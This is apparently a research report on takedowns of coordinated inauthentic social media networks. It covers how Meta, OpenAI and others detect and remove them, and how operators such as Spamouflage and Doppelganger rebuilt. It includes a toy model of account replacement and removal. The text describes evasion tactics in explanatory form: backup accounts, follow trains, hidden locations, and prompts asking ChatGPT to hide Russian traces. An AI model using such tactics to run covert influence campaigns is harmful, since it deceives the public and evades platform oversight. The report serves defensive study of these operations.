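# What happened after platforms removed coordinated inauthentic networks, and what it implies for AI-run influence operations

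## How platforms find and remove coordinated fake networks

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. On social media it usually consists of accounts under invented names, pages posing as local news outlets or activist groups, adverts, and websites that the accounts link to. Investigators call each of these an asset if the operation controls it. Since 2017 the owners of the large platforms have removed hundreds of such networks, and many of the people who ran them have tried to come back. Much of the public record comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and other investigators have largely adopted its vocabulary.

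### Why the rule concerns behaviour

Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) for networks of accounts that work together to mislead people about who runs them. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy prohibits deception by any network of assets controlled by the same person or group. The deception counts as CIB when "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or to look genuine. Meta calls it foreign interference if the operators work from a different country than their audience, but domestic networks also break the rule.

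This definition does not depend on what the posts claim, and often the posts alone would give no ground for removal. One network in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to American readers, but its operators lied about who was spreading them. A rule about behaviour also means Meta does not have to judge political opinions. In the same period, it removed both Russian networks that attacked Ukraine and a network of 88 accounts, linked to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, that urged support for Ukraine's military.

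The rule against inauthentic behaviour is a poor fit when real people organise under their own names. In September 2021 Facebook (now Meta) added a separate policy on "coordinated social harm" and used it at once against much of a German network promoting the Querdenken conspiracy theory, which had fed resistance to Covid restrictions. The policy covered groups that did not break the standards on inauthenticity, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). Covert operators also hire real people. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) describes freelancers who ran Pages posing as local African media on behalf of Russian clients, seemingly without knowing it. Meta announced at the same time that when it removed an operation's operators, the genuine communities they had targeted or co-opted should stay online.

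Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior used to require that operators pursue strategic objectives and aim mainly at manipulating public debate. Meta has since dropped both conditions.

### From the first lead to the watch for returns

A takedown removes a network's known assets from one service, usually all at once. The International Burke Institute case shows most of the steps. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that cast Russia in a favourable light.

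Platforms find fake networks through their own investigations and through leads from AI companies and outside researchers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The users behind them wrote their ChatGPT prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The posts led OpenAI to the website of an institute, where 34 of the 36 articles it sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, and Meta found the operation's Facebook and Instagram assets after reviewing information from OpenAI. In another case, GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, first drew attention to a fictitious polling institute aimed at Moldova, and Meta later tied the institute to a Russian network.

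Investigators then work out what else the same people control. Meta relies on behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Several accounts may post identical text in quick succession, or a group of dormant Pages may change their names at once, as happened shortly before a Russian campaign aimed at Hungary's 2026 election. Shared devices, internet connections or web domains can connect accounts that never interact in public. Operators try to keep these separate, so investigators may miss part of a network.

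Investigators have to judge how strongly a single link ties accounts together. OpenAI concluded in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that two clusters of accounts on X were probably one network, because accounts in one cluster repeatedly amplified the other and both quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI also noticed that one account had shared images from an older Chinese operation, but considered this too little evidence to establish a connection.

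Once a platform has mapped a network well enough, it removes everything on the map at once, including adverts. Meta calls this network disruption and argues that it makes it harder for the operator to return than piecemeal removal does. An operator who loses one account at a time keeps most of the audience and can learn from each loss what gave the account away. In the Burke case, Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. The network had spent about $6,400 on adverts.

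Meta's August 2026 report lists 1,263 removed assets for an Israeli influence-for-hire network and ten for a Russian network aimed at Hungary. The number of assets is a poor guide to the size of the audience. A network of 38 assets originating in France and Spain had about 184,200 followers on its Pages, while the 88 pro-Ukrainian accounts had about 500 followers, all on Instagram.

If an operation runs websites, the platform can also block links to them. This matters most for operations that use social media mainly to send readers elsewhere. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) reported one such operation, the Russian network later known as Doppelganger, which had over 60 websites impersonating news outlets. A block stops people from sharing the address on Facebook or Instagram, but the site stays online.

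Meta also publishes threat indicators, meaning web domains and other technical traces of an operation, in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other companies can search their own services for the same traces, and each decides whether to act. Meta's public reports give a network's origin, its targets, the number of assets and followers, and usually the advertising spend. The reports omit part of Meta's enforcement, which is one of several gaps in the public data.

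After that, the platform watches for removed networks to return. Meta uses automated systems and human investigators to look for new assets connected to networks it has already removed. In the first half of 2026, it removed several clusters belonging to people at the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company that Meta had linked to Doppelganger in 2022. One cluster had 21 assets with about 1,300 followers.

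### Accounts, websites, suppliers and people

Defenders can target four parts of an influence operation: its accounts, its websites and hosting, its suppliers, and the people and money behind it. No single company or government has power over all four, and an operation that loses one may keep the rest.

Only the owner of a service can remove accounts from it, so when Meta removed the Burke network, it could not reach most of the operation's audience, which was on Telegram. The network had about 200 followers on its Facebook Pages and about 200 on Instagram, whereas the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 each, by OpenAI's count.

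A website depends on a registrar, which sells the domain name, and a hosting company, which keeps the pages online. Either can cut off the site for all readers, not just those on one platform. Meta says the scam domains it blocked came from a handful of registrars, which could refuse to register them. The operator can still buy another domain, so the effect depends on how quickly a replacement site appears and how many readers find it.

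Suppliers include freelancers, public relations firms, and account farms, which create fake profiles in bulk for sale. Some of the profiles in the French and Spanish network appear to have come from such farms. Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, outsourced work to the same contractor. Closing down a shared supplier could in principle disrupt several operations at once, but the supply of fake accounts is large. In its work against fraud, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing for later use.

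AI companies have also become suppliers to these operations, and they can impose a model ban, which closes the accounts an operation uses to reach their models. Much of an operation can continue after a ban. The articles on the Burke website, for example, did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also points out that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Losing one supplier may therefore not stop them.

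Governments can sanction and prosecute the people behind a network and seize their assets. Meta says a joint operation against scammers contributed to 63 arrests, but it reports no arrests in any of the nine influence cases it summarises in the same document. This is probably partly because many influence operators work for the government of the country they live in, or with its tolerance. The work may also continue after an organisation closes. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind some of the earliest networks that platforms exposed, shut down in 2023. In 2026 Meta removed a network of 41 assets with about 64,600 Page followers, and some of the people behind it had previously been suspected of ties to the agency.

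### The Breakout Scale

Counts of removed accounts do not show whether an operation reached anyone. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, who later led threat intelligence at Meta, proposed sorting operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. His method compares operations using evidence that outsiders can observe as soon as the material appears.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
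|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, with amplification by mainstream media |
| 5 | Amplification by prominent individuals such as celebrities or political candidates |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

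"Tech and Tariffs", a campaign of likely Chinese origin, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about American technology policy. Its material appeared on X, mostly with little or no visible response, and OpenAI placed it in Category One, the bottom of the scale. The Burke operation reached the lower end of Category Three because it was active on several platforms and there were some signs that real users had picked up its material.

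*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) described "Dark Clark", an operation in which Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person, "Mia Clark". They recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, near the top of its scale and the first it had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 had scored above 2 (Dark Reading, *OpenAI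 Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024).

A rating on the scale measures spread, not persuasion, so an operation can reach Category Five without changing any votes. In these cases, the company that disrupted the operation also assigned its rating. The scale also works better for operations meant to go viral than for those that are not. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that it fails to capture campaigns that work by building relationships or joining communities, where a small audience may be all the operator needs.

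### Who publishes takedowns

Meta's list of its disclosures begins in September 2017. At first, Meta announced removals individually. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, counted over 50 networks removed in the preceding year. Meta moved to monthly bulletins in 2020 and quarterly reports in 2022, and it has published twice a year since December 2025.

Twitter, now X, formerly kept an archive of posts from state-linked accounts it had removed. This let outside researchers study the posts themselves, which Meta's summaries do not provide. The German Marshall Fund's *A View from the Digital Trenches*, for instance, drew on Twitter's data from more than 3,800 Internet Research Agency accounts. Google lists the channels and accounts it closes in periodic bulletins. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models, which show the operators'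 prompts and sometimes their internal paperwork, material that social media platforms rarely see.

By August 2026 Meta had traced CIB networks to 81 countries and found that they had targeted at least 135 countries. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. Russia was the largest source with 53 networks, ahead of Iran with 41 and China with 14. According to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today, those three counts were 39, 31 and 11 at the end of 2024.

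These totals cover the networks Meta found and chose to report, under a definition that changed over time. They also don't show how many separate operators exist, since one organisation can run several networks. ANO Dialog ran two of the networks in the August 2026 report, one aimed at Armenia's election and another at Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries.

Meta says of its enforcement across influence operations, scams, spyware and terrorism that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Carnegie, a US think tank, compared ten ways of countering disinformation and found that removing inauthentic networks appears modestly effective, though knowledge about it is limited. An operation loses its accounts and followers in a takedown, but it usually keeps its staff, budget and orders, so the staff can start again. Rebuilding takes time and money, but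 it might take much less of both if AI agents did the work.

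## How regrowth is measured

Regrowth happens when the same operators rebuild a removed network on the same service. To judge how far a takedown set an operation back, an investigator would want to know how soon the operators returned, how many accounts and followers they regained, and what resources they used to rebuild. Platforms publish some of these figures for the day of the takedown but very few for the months after it.

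### Six measures

The time to return is the number of days between a takedown and the operators' first new activity on the same service. Both dates are hard to establish. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the Russian operation Doppelganger suddenly stopped in late January 2026 and came back in March, this time aimed at Hungary. Meta gave no cause for the pause. If the operators were preparing for the Hungarian election, the gap reflects their schedule more than the strength of Meta's defences. Some accounts that look like part of a return may also have survived the takedown. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) connected live accounts to a removed Turkish network, and a year after the researchers collected those accounts, Twitter had suspended only about 31% of them.

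Account lifetime is the time from an account's first use to its removal. Outsiders usually have to estimate it. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) examined 7,723 Twitter accounts with computer-generated profile pictures and found that, nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of them. Without the date of each suspension, the researchers could not calculate how long the accounts had lasted. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri et al., 2022) also lacked these dates and used the last tweet by or about an account to estimate when it was suspended. An account that went quiet weeks before its suspension would therefore seem shorter-lived than it was.

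Average account lifespans can mislead because they often cover only the accounts that a platform removed. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018), a study of spammers who advertised phone numbers on five social networks, put the average life of a suspended account at 33 days. But six months after the data collection, the networks had still not suspended 69% of the accounts, so the average over all accounts must have been much longer.

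The replacement rate is the number of new accounts an operation brings into use per day. Creation dates are a poor guide to this rate because operators may keep accounts in reserve. Many of the accounts studied in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) sat unused for a year or more. Sometimes operators have to replace people rather than accounts. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes Russian-backed campaigns in Africa that quickly found new social media managers after Meta removed the old ones. In one campaign, the removed freelancers also returned, often with fake accounts and similar brand names. Meta gave no figures for how often this happened or how long it took.

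The live audience is the number of followers held by accounts that the platform has not yet removed. Platforms instead report the audience lost on the day of the takedown. One of the African networks had about 621,400 Page followers, while a Russian network aimed at Moldova had 146. These numbers show how much the operators would have to rebuild, but not how much they did rebuild or how many followers were real people paying attention. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* reports that six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

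Cost per view would be the best measure of whether takedowns make influence more expensive. If the cost rises after each takedown, enforcement is hurting the operation even when its account numbers recover. Meta publishes advertising spend but not views, and it cannot see what operators pay for staff or accounts. Dividing spend by Page followers gives about 17 cents per follower for the large African network and about $16 for the International Burke Institute. This comparison is rough because an advert can reach many people who never follow the Page. Doppelganger's adverts on Meta's services carry no links and build no following, so only views would measure their effect.

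Finally, an operation's presence on other services shows whether a takedown stopped it or moved it. Meta wrote in December 2025 that recent campaigns by Endless Mayfly, a long-running Iranian operation, had abandoned Meta's platforms. Measured only on those platforms, that would count as a complete success, but the operation had been active elsewhere during the 2024 US election campaign.

### A simple model of replacement and removal

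A small calculation shows how these measures depend on one another. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose an operation brings r new accounts into use every day, and each live account has a chance d of being removed that day. A network of N accounts then gains r accounts and loses about d·N per day, so it grows or shrinks until the two are equal, at N = r/d.

An average account lasts 1/d days. If each account gains g followers a day until it is removed, the average live account in a settled network has g/d followers. Multiplying this by the number of live accounts, r/d, gives a live audience of r·g/d². The removal rate d is squared because faster removal leaves fewer accounts and gives each one less time to attract followers.

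Suppose an operator creates 50 accounts a day (r = 50), the platform removes 5% of the network's accounts each day (d = 0.05), and each account gains 2 followers a day (g = 2). Accounts then last 20 days on average, and the network settles at 1,000 accounts with an average of 40 followers each, or 40,000 in total.

| Situation | r | d | Live accounts | Live audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled network | 50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
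| Just after a sweep of 90% | 50 | 0.05 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 14 days after the sweep | 50 | 0.05 | about 550 | about 9,500 |
| Removal rate raised for good | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| Operators then replace ten times faster | 500 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

If the platform removes 90% of the accounts in a single sweep and then carries on as before, the network grows back towards 1,000 accounts because r and d have not changed. It regains half of the lost accounts in about 14 days. The audience recovers more slowly, taking almost five weeks to regain half of its loss, because the new accounts start with no followers. Over the whole recovery, the operation loses as much audience as if all its accounts had been inactive for 36 days.

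A lasting rise in the removal rate, by contrast, keeps the network smaller unless the operators create accounts faster. If the platform removes half of all live accounts every day, so that d = 0.5, the network settles at 100 accounts and 400 followers. The operators can get back to 1,000 accounts by creating them ten times faster. But each account now lasts two days on average and gathers four followers, so the audience is only 4,000. To get back to 40,000 followers, they would need to create 5,000 accounts a day, a hundred times the original number.

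In the last row of the table, the number of accounts has fully recovered, but the operation has lost 90% of its audience and is working ten times as hard. The live audience is therefore a better measure of regrowth than the number of accounts, at least for operations that depend on followers.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that accounts gain followers gradually. An operator who buys followers can give each account a large number on its first day. The follower count then falls only in proportion to the removal rate, not to its square. Bought followers are often fake, though, so the count may recover while the number of real readers does not. The Israeli influence-for-hire network that Meta removed in 2026 used clusters of automated accounts to boost engagement with its main ones. It had about 248,000 Instagram followers, and Meta did not say how many were genuine.

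An operator with a stock of old accounts can bring hundreds into use the day after a sweep, so r is not constant. Recovery may take hours instead of weeks, and growth may then slow sharply once the stock runs out. Older accounts may also be safer from removal, since Pierri et al. found that Twitter suspended newly created accounts significantly sooner than old ones.

Accounts do not all face the same risk of removal. Among the suspended accounts in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, about 35% were suspended within a day of their first post, but others lasted for months, and the average lifespan was 33 days. If the removal rate were constant and the average the same, only about 3% would be suspended on the first day.

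This spread greatly affects audience size. If the settled network still adds 50 accounts a day, but 90% of them last two days on average and the other 10% last 182, the average life is still 20 days and the network still has 1,000 accounts. Its audience, however, is about 330,000 instead of 40,000, and nearly all of it belongs to the few long-lived accounts. A platform could therefore report a short average lifetime and still be missing the accounts with the largest audiences.

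The model also treats each removal as a separate event. Platforms often remove linked accounts together, which is the purpose of the network disruption that Meta's *Security* page describes. If the whole network had a 5% chance of disappearing each day, its long-run average size would still be 1,000 accounts, but it would repeatedly grow by 50 accounts a day, fall to zero and start again. Estimates of regrowth would then depend heavily on the day of the count.

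### A simulation without regrowth

Researchers can also estimate what a takedown would achieve if nobody came back. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the ten weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023. It found 11 groups, totalling 541 accounts, whose members retweeted the same accounts or copied the same text so consistently that coincidence was unlikely.

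The researchers then looked at 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted. An AI model, GPT 5.2, flagged 12 as misleading, and one researcher checked those 12. The results therefore omit any misleading posts the model missed. Together, 178 accounts had retweeted the 12 posts 237 times.

In the first simulation, the platform knows which posts are misleading and removes the accounts that retweeted them most. Removing nine accounts eliminates 18.6% of the misleading retweets and all coordinated support for five of the 12 posts. Removing 30 accounts eliminates 37.1% of the retweets, but still only five posts lose all coordinated support. Each additional removal tends to have less effect because eight accounts had retweeted five misleading posts each, while 147 had retweeted only one.

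The early success probably comes from a single group of eight accounts that had jointly retweeted five posts falsely claiming that Al Jazeera staged footage of dead bodies. Removing that group would stop exactly five posts from spreading.

In the second simulation, the platform does not know which posts are misleading and removes the accounts that were most active across all 191 posts. This removes far fewer misleading retweets than in the first simulation and silences none of the 12 misleading posts, even after 30 removals, because the busiest accounts were mostly spreading advocacy. Some of the groups looked like open campaigning, including one that had copied a call for a ceasefire from a Quaker lobbying organisation.

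Elmas and colleagues can therefore identify which accounts carried the most misleading material and show that activity alone is a poor way to find them. They cannot estimate how long the benefit of removing those accounts would last, because their simulation uses a fixed network and, as they acknowledge, leaves out replacement accounts, changes in behaviour and movement to other platforms. It also deletes every retweet a removed account ever made, as if the platform had acted before its first retweet.

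An operation that brought even a modest 50 accounts a day into use could replace the nine most active accounts in less than five hours. The new accounts would have fewer followers, so their retweets would reach fewer people at first, but the retweeting could resume the same day. The 18.6% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the direct effect of removing those nine accounts.

### Gaps in the record

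To put real values into a model with regrowth, researchers would need to know about the returns that platforms miss, but platforms have no record of these. Suppose that in the settled network above, the platform can recognise 40 of the 50 new accounts each day but never the other ten. Its records would show a stable network of 800 accounts, while after a year there would be another 3,650 undetected accounts.

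For the same reason, a rise in recorded returns may mean that more operators are coming back or that the platform has become better at recognising them. Returns by careless operators are also more likely to be recorded. Meta could connect Endless Mayfly's networks over many years partly because the operators kept using the same small Iranian hosting company and reused technical elements of their websites. The 2024 sites were also linked, through one web designer, to a core group of accounts in the original network from nearly ten years earlier. If the operators had changed these habits, Meta might have recorded the later networks as new operations, or not found them.

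Attribution is uncertain even when a platform finds the accounts. DiResta points out that login patterns and internet addresses may show that a network works from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. A network counts as regrowth only if the same operators run it, so a mistake about who they are can cause a returning network to be counted as new, or a new one as a return. Attributions can also change later. Meta removed the first Endless Mayfly network in 2018 but did not attribute the operation to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian propaganda group under US sanctions, until December 2025. Counts of that group's returns made before then would have been different.

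There is also no control group, so nobody knows what a removed network would have done if the platform had left it alone. Operations slow down when an election ends or a client stops paying, and a takedown in the same month may appear to have caused the slowdown. A partial comparison is possible when one platform removes an operation and another leaves it up. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied online abuse, found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. But this comparison is flawed, since operators who lose their Facebook accounts may put more effort into X.

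Most judgements about whether removals succeeded come from the companies that carried them out. Writing about Endless Mayfly, Meta said that its efforts "are working" and that the operators had slowed down, but it published no figures for their pace before and after. In a submission under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta said it had removed campaigns in Poland and Belarus before they could build authentic audiences. Yet its December 2025 report lists about 49,000 Page followers for a Polish network it removed in roughly the same period. Either Meta considered most of those followers fake, or its claim of early removal was overstated.

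Operators also have reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress whoever pays them. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) warned that what was known about influence operations rested largely on data from these two parties, both of which can overstate what the operations achieve. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and Douek, 2021) adds that ambiguities and inconsistencies in the platforms' work give platforms perverse incentives in enforcement and distort what the public learns from it.

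### The loss of outside data

Outside researchers could once check some of this work. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, many of them based on data from the platforms. Its researchers could follow an operation across several services, which a single platform could not do. DiResta, who worked on these analyses, recalls that the evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not.

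Twitter made its last major release on 26 October 2022, giving researchers data on the six networks aimed at the midterms. Elon Musk bought the company the next day. Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November and found that the networks had mostly failed to reach anyone. Within months the cooperation had broken down, as members of Congress and other critics accused the researchers of helping the government censor Americans. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the platforms' arrangements for sharing information about influence networks. Stanford's observatory closed under political pressure.

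X's next public takedown of this kind, in 2026, shows how much less outsiders now learn. The company said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which around 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. It did not say how much attention those posts received or what the other accounts were doing. Politicians soon blamed all 200,000 for opposition to data centres. A researcher at Clemson University reconstructed part of the network and found it had essentially no audience.

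Meta still publishes reports, but now only twice a year, which is half as often as before. When it announced the change in December 2025, Meta said the new schedule would allow deeper analysis. But in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which covers its transparency reports as a group, Meta said it wanted to match the timing of reports required by EU law. Longer gaps make fast regrowth harder to see. A network can disappear, return and change its targets between two reports, as Doppelganger did in the first half of 2026, and outsiders then depend on Meta for the dates.

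Only researchers whom Meta approves can access data on the removed accounts. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes an archive of formerly public posts from networks the company has disrupted, which qualified outsiders can analyze inside its research system. The archive could help them study how removed networks behaved, but it doesn't cover networks Meta never found.

Many researchers still rely on data that Twitter released years ago. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used data on state-backed campaigns from several countries to simulate how far a message would spread if it started from an operation's accounts, compared with the same number of well-connected accounts. In most of the Iranian campaigns, the message spread further from the operation's accounts, while in the Russian and Chinese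 campaigns it generally spread less far. Follower counts would not show this difference, and a rebuilt network might regain its followers without regaining its position in the wider network.

The data set includes ordinary users who posted on the same topics at the same time, so researchers can compare an operation's accounts with genuine ones. It has no similar comparison group of operations that Twitter found but left running. The releases also ended about a month before ChatGPT became public, so they contain almost nothing about how networks that use chatbots behave or recover.

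## Networks that rebuilt on the same platform

Some operators have had a replacement account running within a day of a takedown, but winning back readers has been much harder. The best-documented case is Spamouflage, a Chinese operation that returned repeatedly between 2019 and 2023, although few real people ever read its posts.

### How operators rebuild a network

Operators can return fastest by switching to backup accounts they already have. *Information Operations in Turkey*, which examined Twitter accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP, found 68 removed accounts whose owners had labelled them as backups. The same researchers found two backups for @TEN_GOP, an account with over 150,000 followers that the Internet Research Agency ran in the name of Tennessee's Republicans.

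Spamouflage's operators did something similar for "Li Ruoshui", an invented woman whose profile picture showed a Chinese actress. *Spamouflage Breakout* (2021), a report by Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng for the network analysis company Graphika, recorded seven Twitter accounts that used this name and picture one after another. Twitter removed the third account on 21 December 2020. The fourth had existed since October, and the operators were posting from it within a day of the removal.

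Old followers then have to find the new account. Li Ruoshui's operators began the new account with a post explaining that Twitter had suspended the previous one and thanking readers for their support. The operators of another invented woman, "He Jingrun", posted screenshots to prove that the new account belonged to the same person. At least two Chinese diplomats retweeted the announcement of her return. Graphika found no evidence that the diplomats who shared Spamouflage's posts knew the accounts were fake.

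A replacement account can regain its predecessor's follower count before it regains the real readers. Li Ruoshui's third account had just over 2,000 followers in late November 2020, and the fourth had 1,594 about two days after it started posting. But hundreds of the fourth account's followers were spam accounts, which the operators had probably bought. Most of its 150 newest followers were Spanish-speaking accounts like those that had followed the third account. The operators had therefore regained almost 80% of the follower count, but probably a much smaller share of the real readers.

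Turkish operators relied on mutual following, using "follow trains", which are tweets that list several accounts for readers to follow. About 1.1 million of the removed Turkish network's 37 million tweets were follow trains. A new account listed in one can gain followers quickly if enough of the old network remains to post it. On Facebook, operators can keep an audience by passing control of a Page from one fake account to another, because the followers stay with the Page. Meta found this in a Turkish network with about 1.3 million Page followers and linked the network to four social media agencies.

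Operators can reuse their material after a platform removes their accounts. Hundreds of Spamouflage accounts posted the same supposedly personal comments on many different sites, occasionally with a serial number still attached, as if someone had copied them from a numbered list. With such a list, operators can start posting from a new account immediately.

These methods also make a returning network easier to recognise. Investigators, like followers, can find the replacement through a familiar name or a reused video. Operators who give up the old identity are harder to trace but have to start again with no audience. Meta removed Pages run by people in Benin who posed as French. The operators then switched from their real accounts to fake and hijacked ones and hid their location, but Meta kept finding and removing the new accounts.

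### Spamouflage from 2019 to 2023

In August 2019, during the mass protests in Hong Kong, Twitter suspended 936 accounts that had attacked the protesters, and attributed the accounts to a Chinese state-backed operation. They were the most active part of a network of about 200,000 accounts, all of which Twitter said it had suspended, according to Global Voices' *Twitter reveals China's information operations on Hong Kong protests* (2019). Facebook announced a removal the same day. Three days later, Google took down 210 YouTube channels, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Covert Social Media Propaganda and Disinformation Related to Hong Kong*.

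Graphika used the data Twitter released to find another network that was still attacking the protesters in September. It mixed political videos with spam about scenery and sport, apparently as camouflage, so Graphika named it Spamouflage. *Spamouflage* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described the network as prolific but low-impact. The platforms removed many of its accounts, and the rest went quiet.

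Within months of Twitter's removals, several companies saw new accounts attacking the Hong Kong protesters. Bloomberg's *Trolls Renew Social Media Attacks on Hong Kong’s Protesters* reported that Astroscreen, a London startup, had examined 30,000 Twitter accounts hostile to the protesters and found that a third were created between August and October 2019. The accounts Twitter had removed were mostly older ones that someone seemed to have bought, whereas many of the new ones had fewer than ten followers. The researchers warned that they could not tie the new accounts to China without data that only the platforms held. Worldwide news coverage of the protests would also have drawn in genuine new users, so the one-third figure does not measure how much of the network was rebuilt.

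Spamouflage reappeared in early 2020, using new and dormant accounts to praise China's response to Covid-19. In April, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) described its return in *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon*. A BBC investigation found more than 1,200 accounts with similar features, but no definitive evidence that the Chinese government was behind them. The platforms removed accounts again. By 13 June, seven weeks after Graphika's April report, the operators were posting English-language videos that attacked the United States. Nimmo, François and colleagues traced the earliest of these videos in *Spamouflage Goes to America*.

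During the second half of 2020, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube often removed Spamouflage's assets within hours of a post. Even so, Graphika counted more than 1,400 different videos from the network between February 2020 and January 2021. *Sophisticated or just persistent* (Thomas, 2021), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation, described much the same cycle in late 2021. Researchers exposed some accounts, the platforms banned them, and over the following weeks the operators replaced them, apparently from commercial suppliers, and posted similar or identical material.

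In August 2023 Meta announced its largest removal of Spamouflage assets, which included 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. Meta began investigating after public reports of activity against a human rights organisation. It found groups of operators in many parts of China who seemed to receive their internet access and instructions from a central source. They worked in shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper.

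Meta linked the network to individuals in Chinese law enforcement and to many separate clusters of spam that the company had been removing since August 2019. Until then, outside researchers had recognised each return mainly by its behaviour and content, and as of August 2020 Graphika had found no connection to the government. Meta's evidence makes it more likely that one operation was behind these returns, but it does not show that the same offices did the work throughout.

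In 2019 the operation concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. By 2023 it had spread to more than 50 platforms and forums, including Reddit, TikTok, Pinterest, Quora, a Nigerian forum, an Indonesian forum and a local site for Chinese speakers in Melbourne. Much of what Meta removed from Facebook consisted of links to articles that the operators had first posted on other sites.

Meta believes that automated detection on the large platforms pushed the operators towards smaller ones. That explanation reflects well on Meta, but it fits the order of events. The spread also made the material harder to remove, because no single company could delete all the copies. Operators typically posted the same article five to ten times from each account, so one article could appear hundreds of times across many services. Meta doubted that they did this to make removal harder and suggested that they may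 simply have been trying to meet a production quota.

### Many accounts, few readers

Almost nobody outside the network responded to most of what Spamouflage posted. One of its YouTube channels, "Malcolm Daly", posted two films in 2016 that drew over 150,000 views. When the channel resumed posting in June 2020, with political material, its 38 new videos drew 472 views in total. The Pages that Meta removed in 2023 had about 560,000 followers, but Meta thinks spam operators built up these followings before Spamouflage acquired the Pages. The followers came mainly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, none of which the operation was targeting. DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* (2023) quotes Nimmo, by then at Meta, calling Spamouflage "the largest, though unsuccessful" covert influence operation known.

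A partial exception came in 2020, when the operators ran hundreds of crude accounts but also about a dozen on Twitter with more developed personalities, a few of which reached real people. One of these, under the name He Jingrun, posted for about a year. China's ambassador to Iran retweeted it 25 times, and a Panamanian news channel with 866,000 followers reposted one of its videos and tagged the account. Venezuela's foreign minister, who had 1.7 million followers, retweeted another, Li Ruoshui, four times.

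Suspension was a real loss for accounts like these. The operators could replace the He Jingrun account in less than a month, but rebuilding a year of contacts would take longer. Ten days after the replacement first tweeted in January 2021, only 35 users had mentioned it.

It is less clear how far removals explain why the rest failed. Spamouflage had little impact when Graphika first found it, and much of its work was careless. Its operators misspelled the names of people they wrote about and put Chinese headlines on English articles. In September 2022 they were still announcing US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had taken place the month before. Such posts would probably have found few readers even if no accounts had been removed. Removals probably mattered more to the personality accounts, which needed time to build relationships.

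An operation with a small audience can still do harm. Spamouflage frequently attacked individuals, including the Chinese-American journalist Jiayang Fan. Large numbers of hostile posts can distress or intimidate their target even if nobody else reads them.

### Accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party

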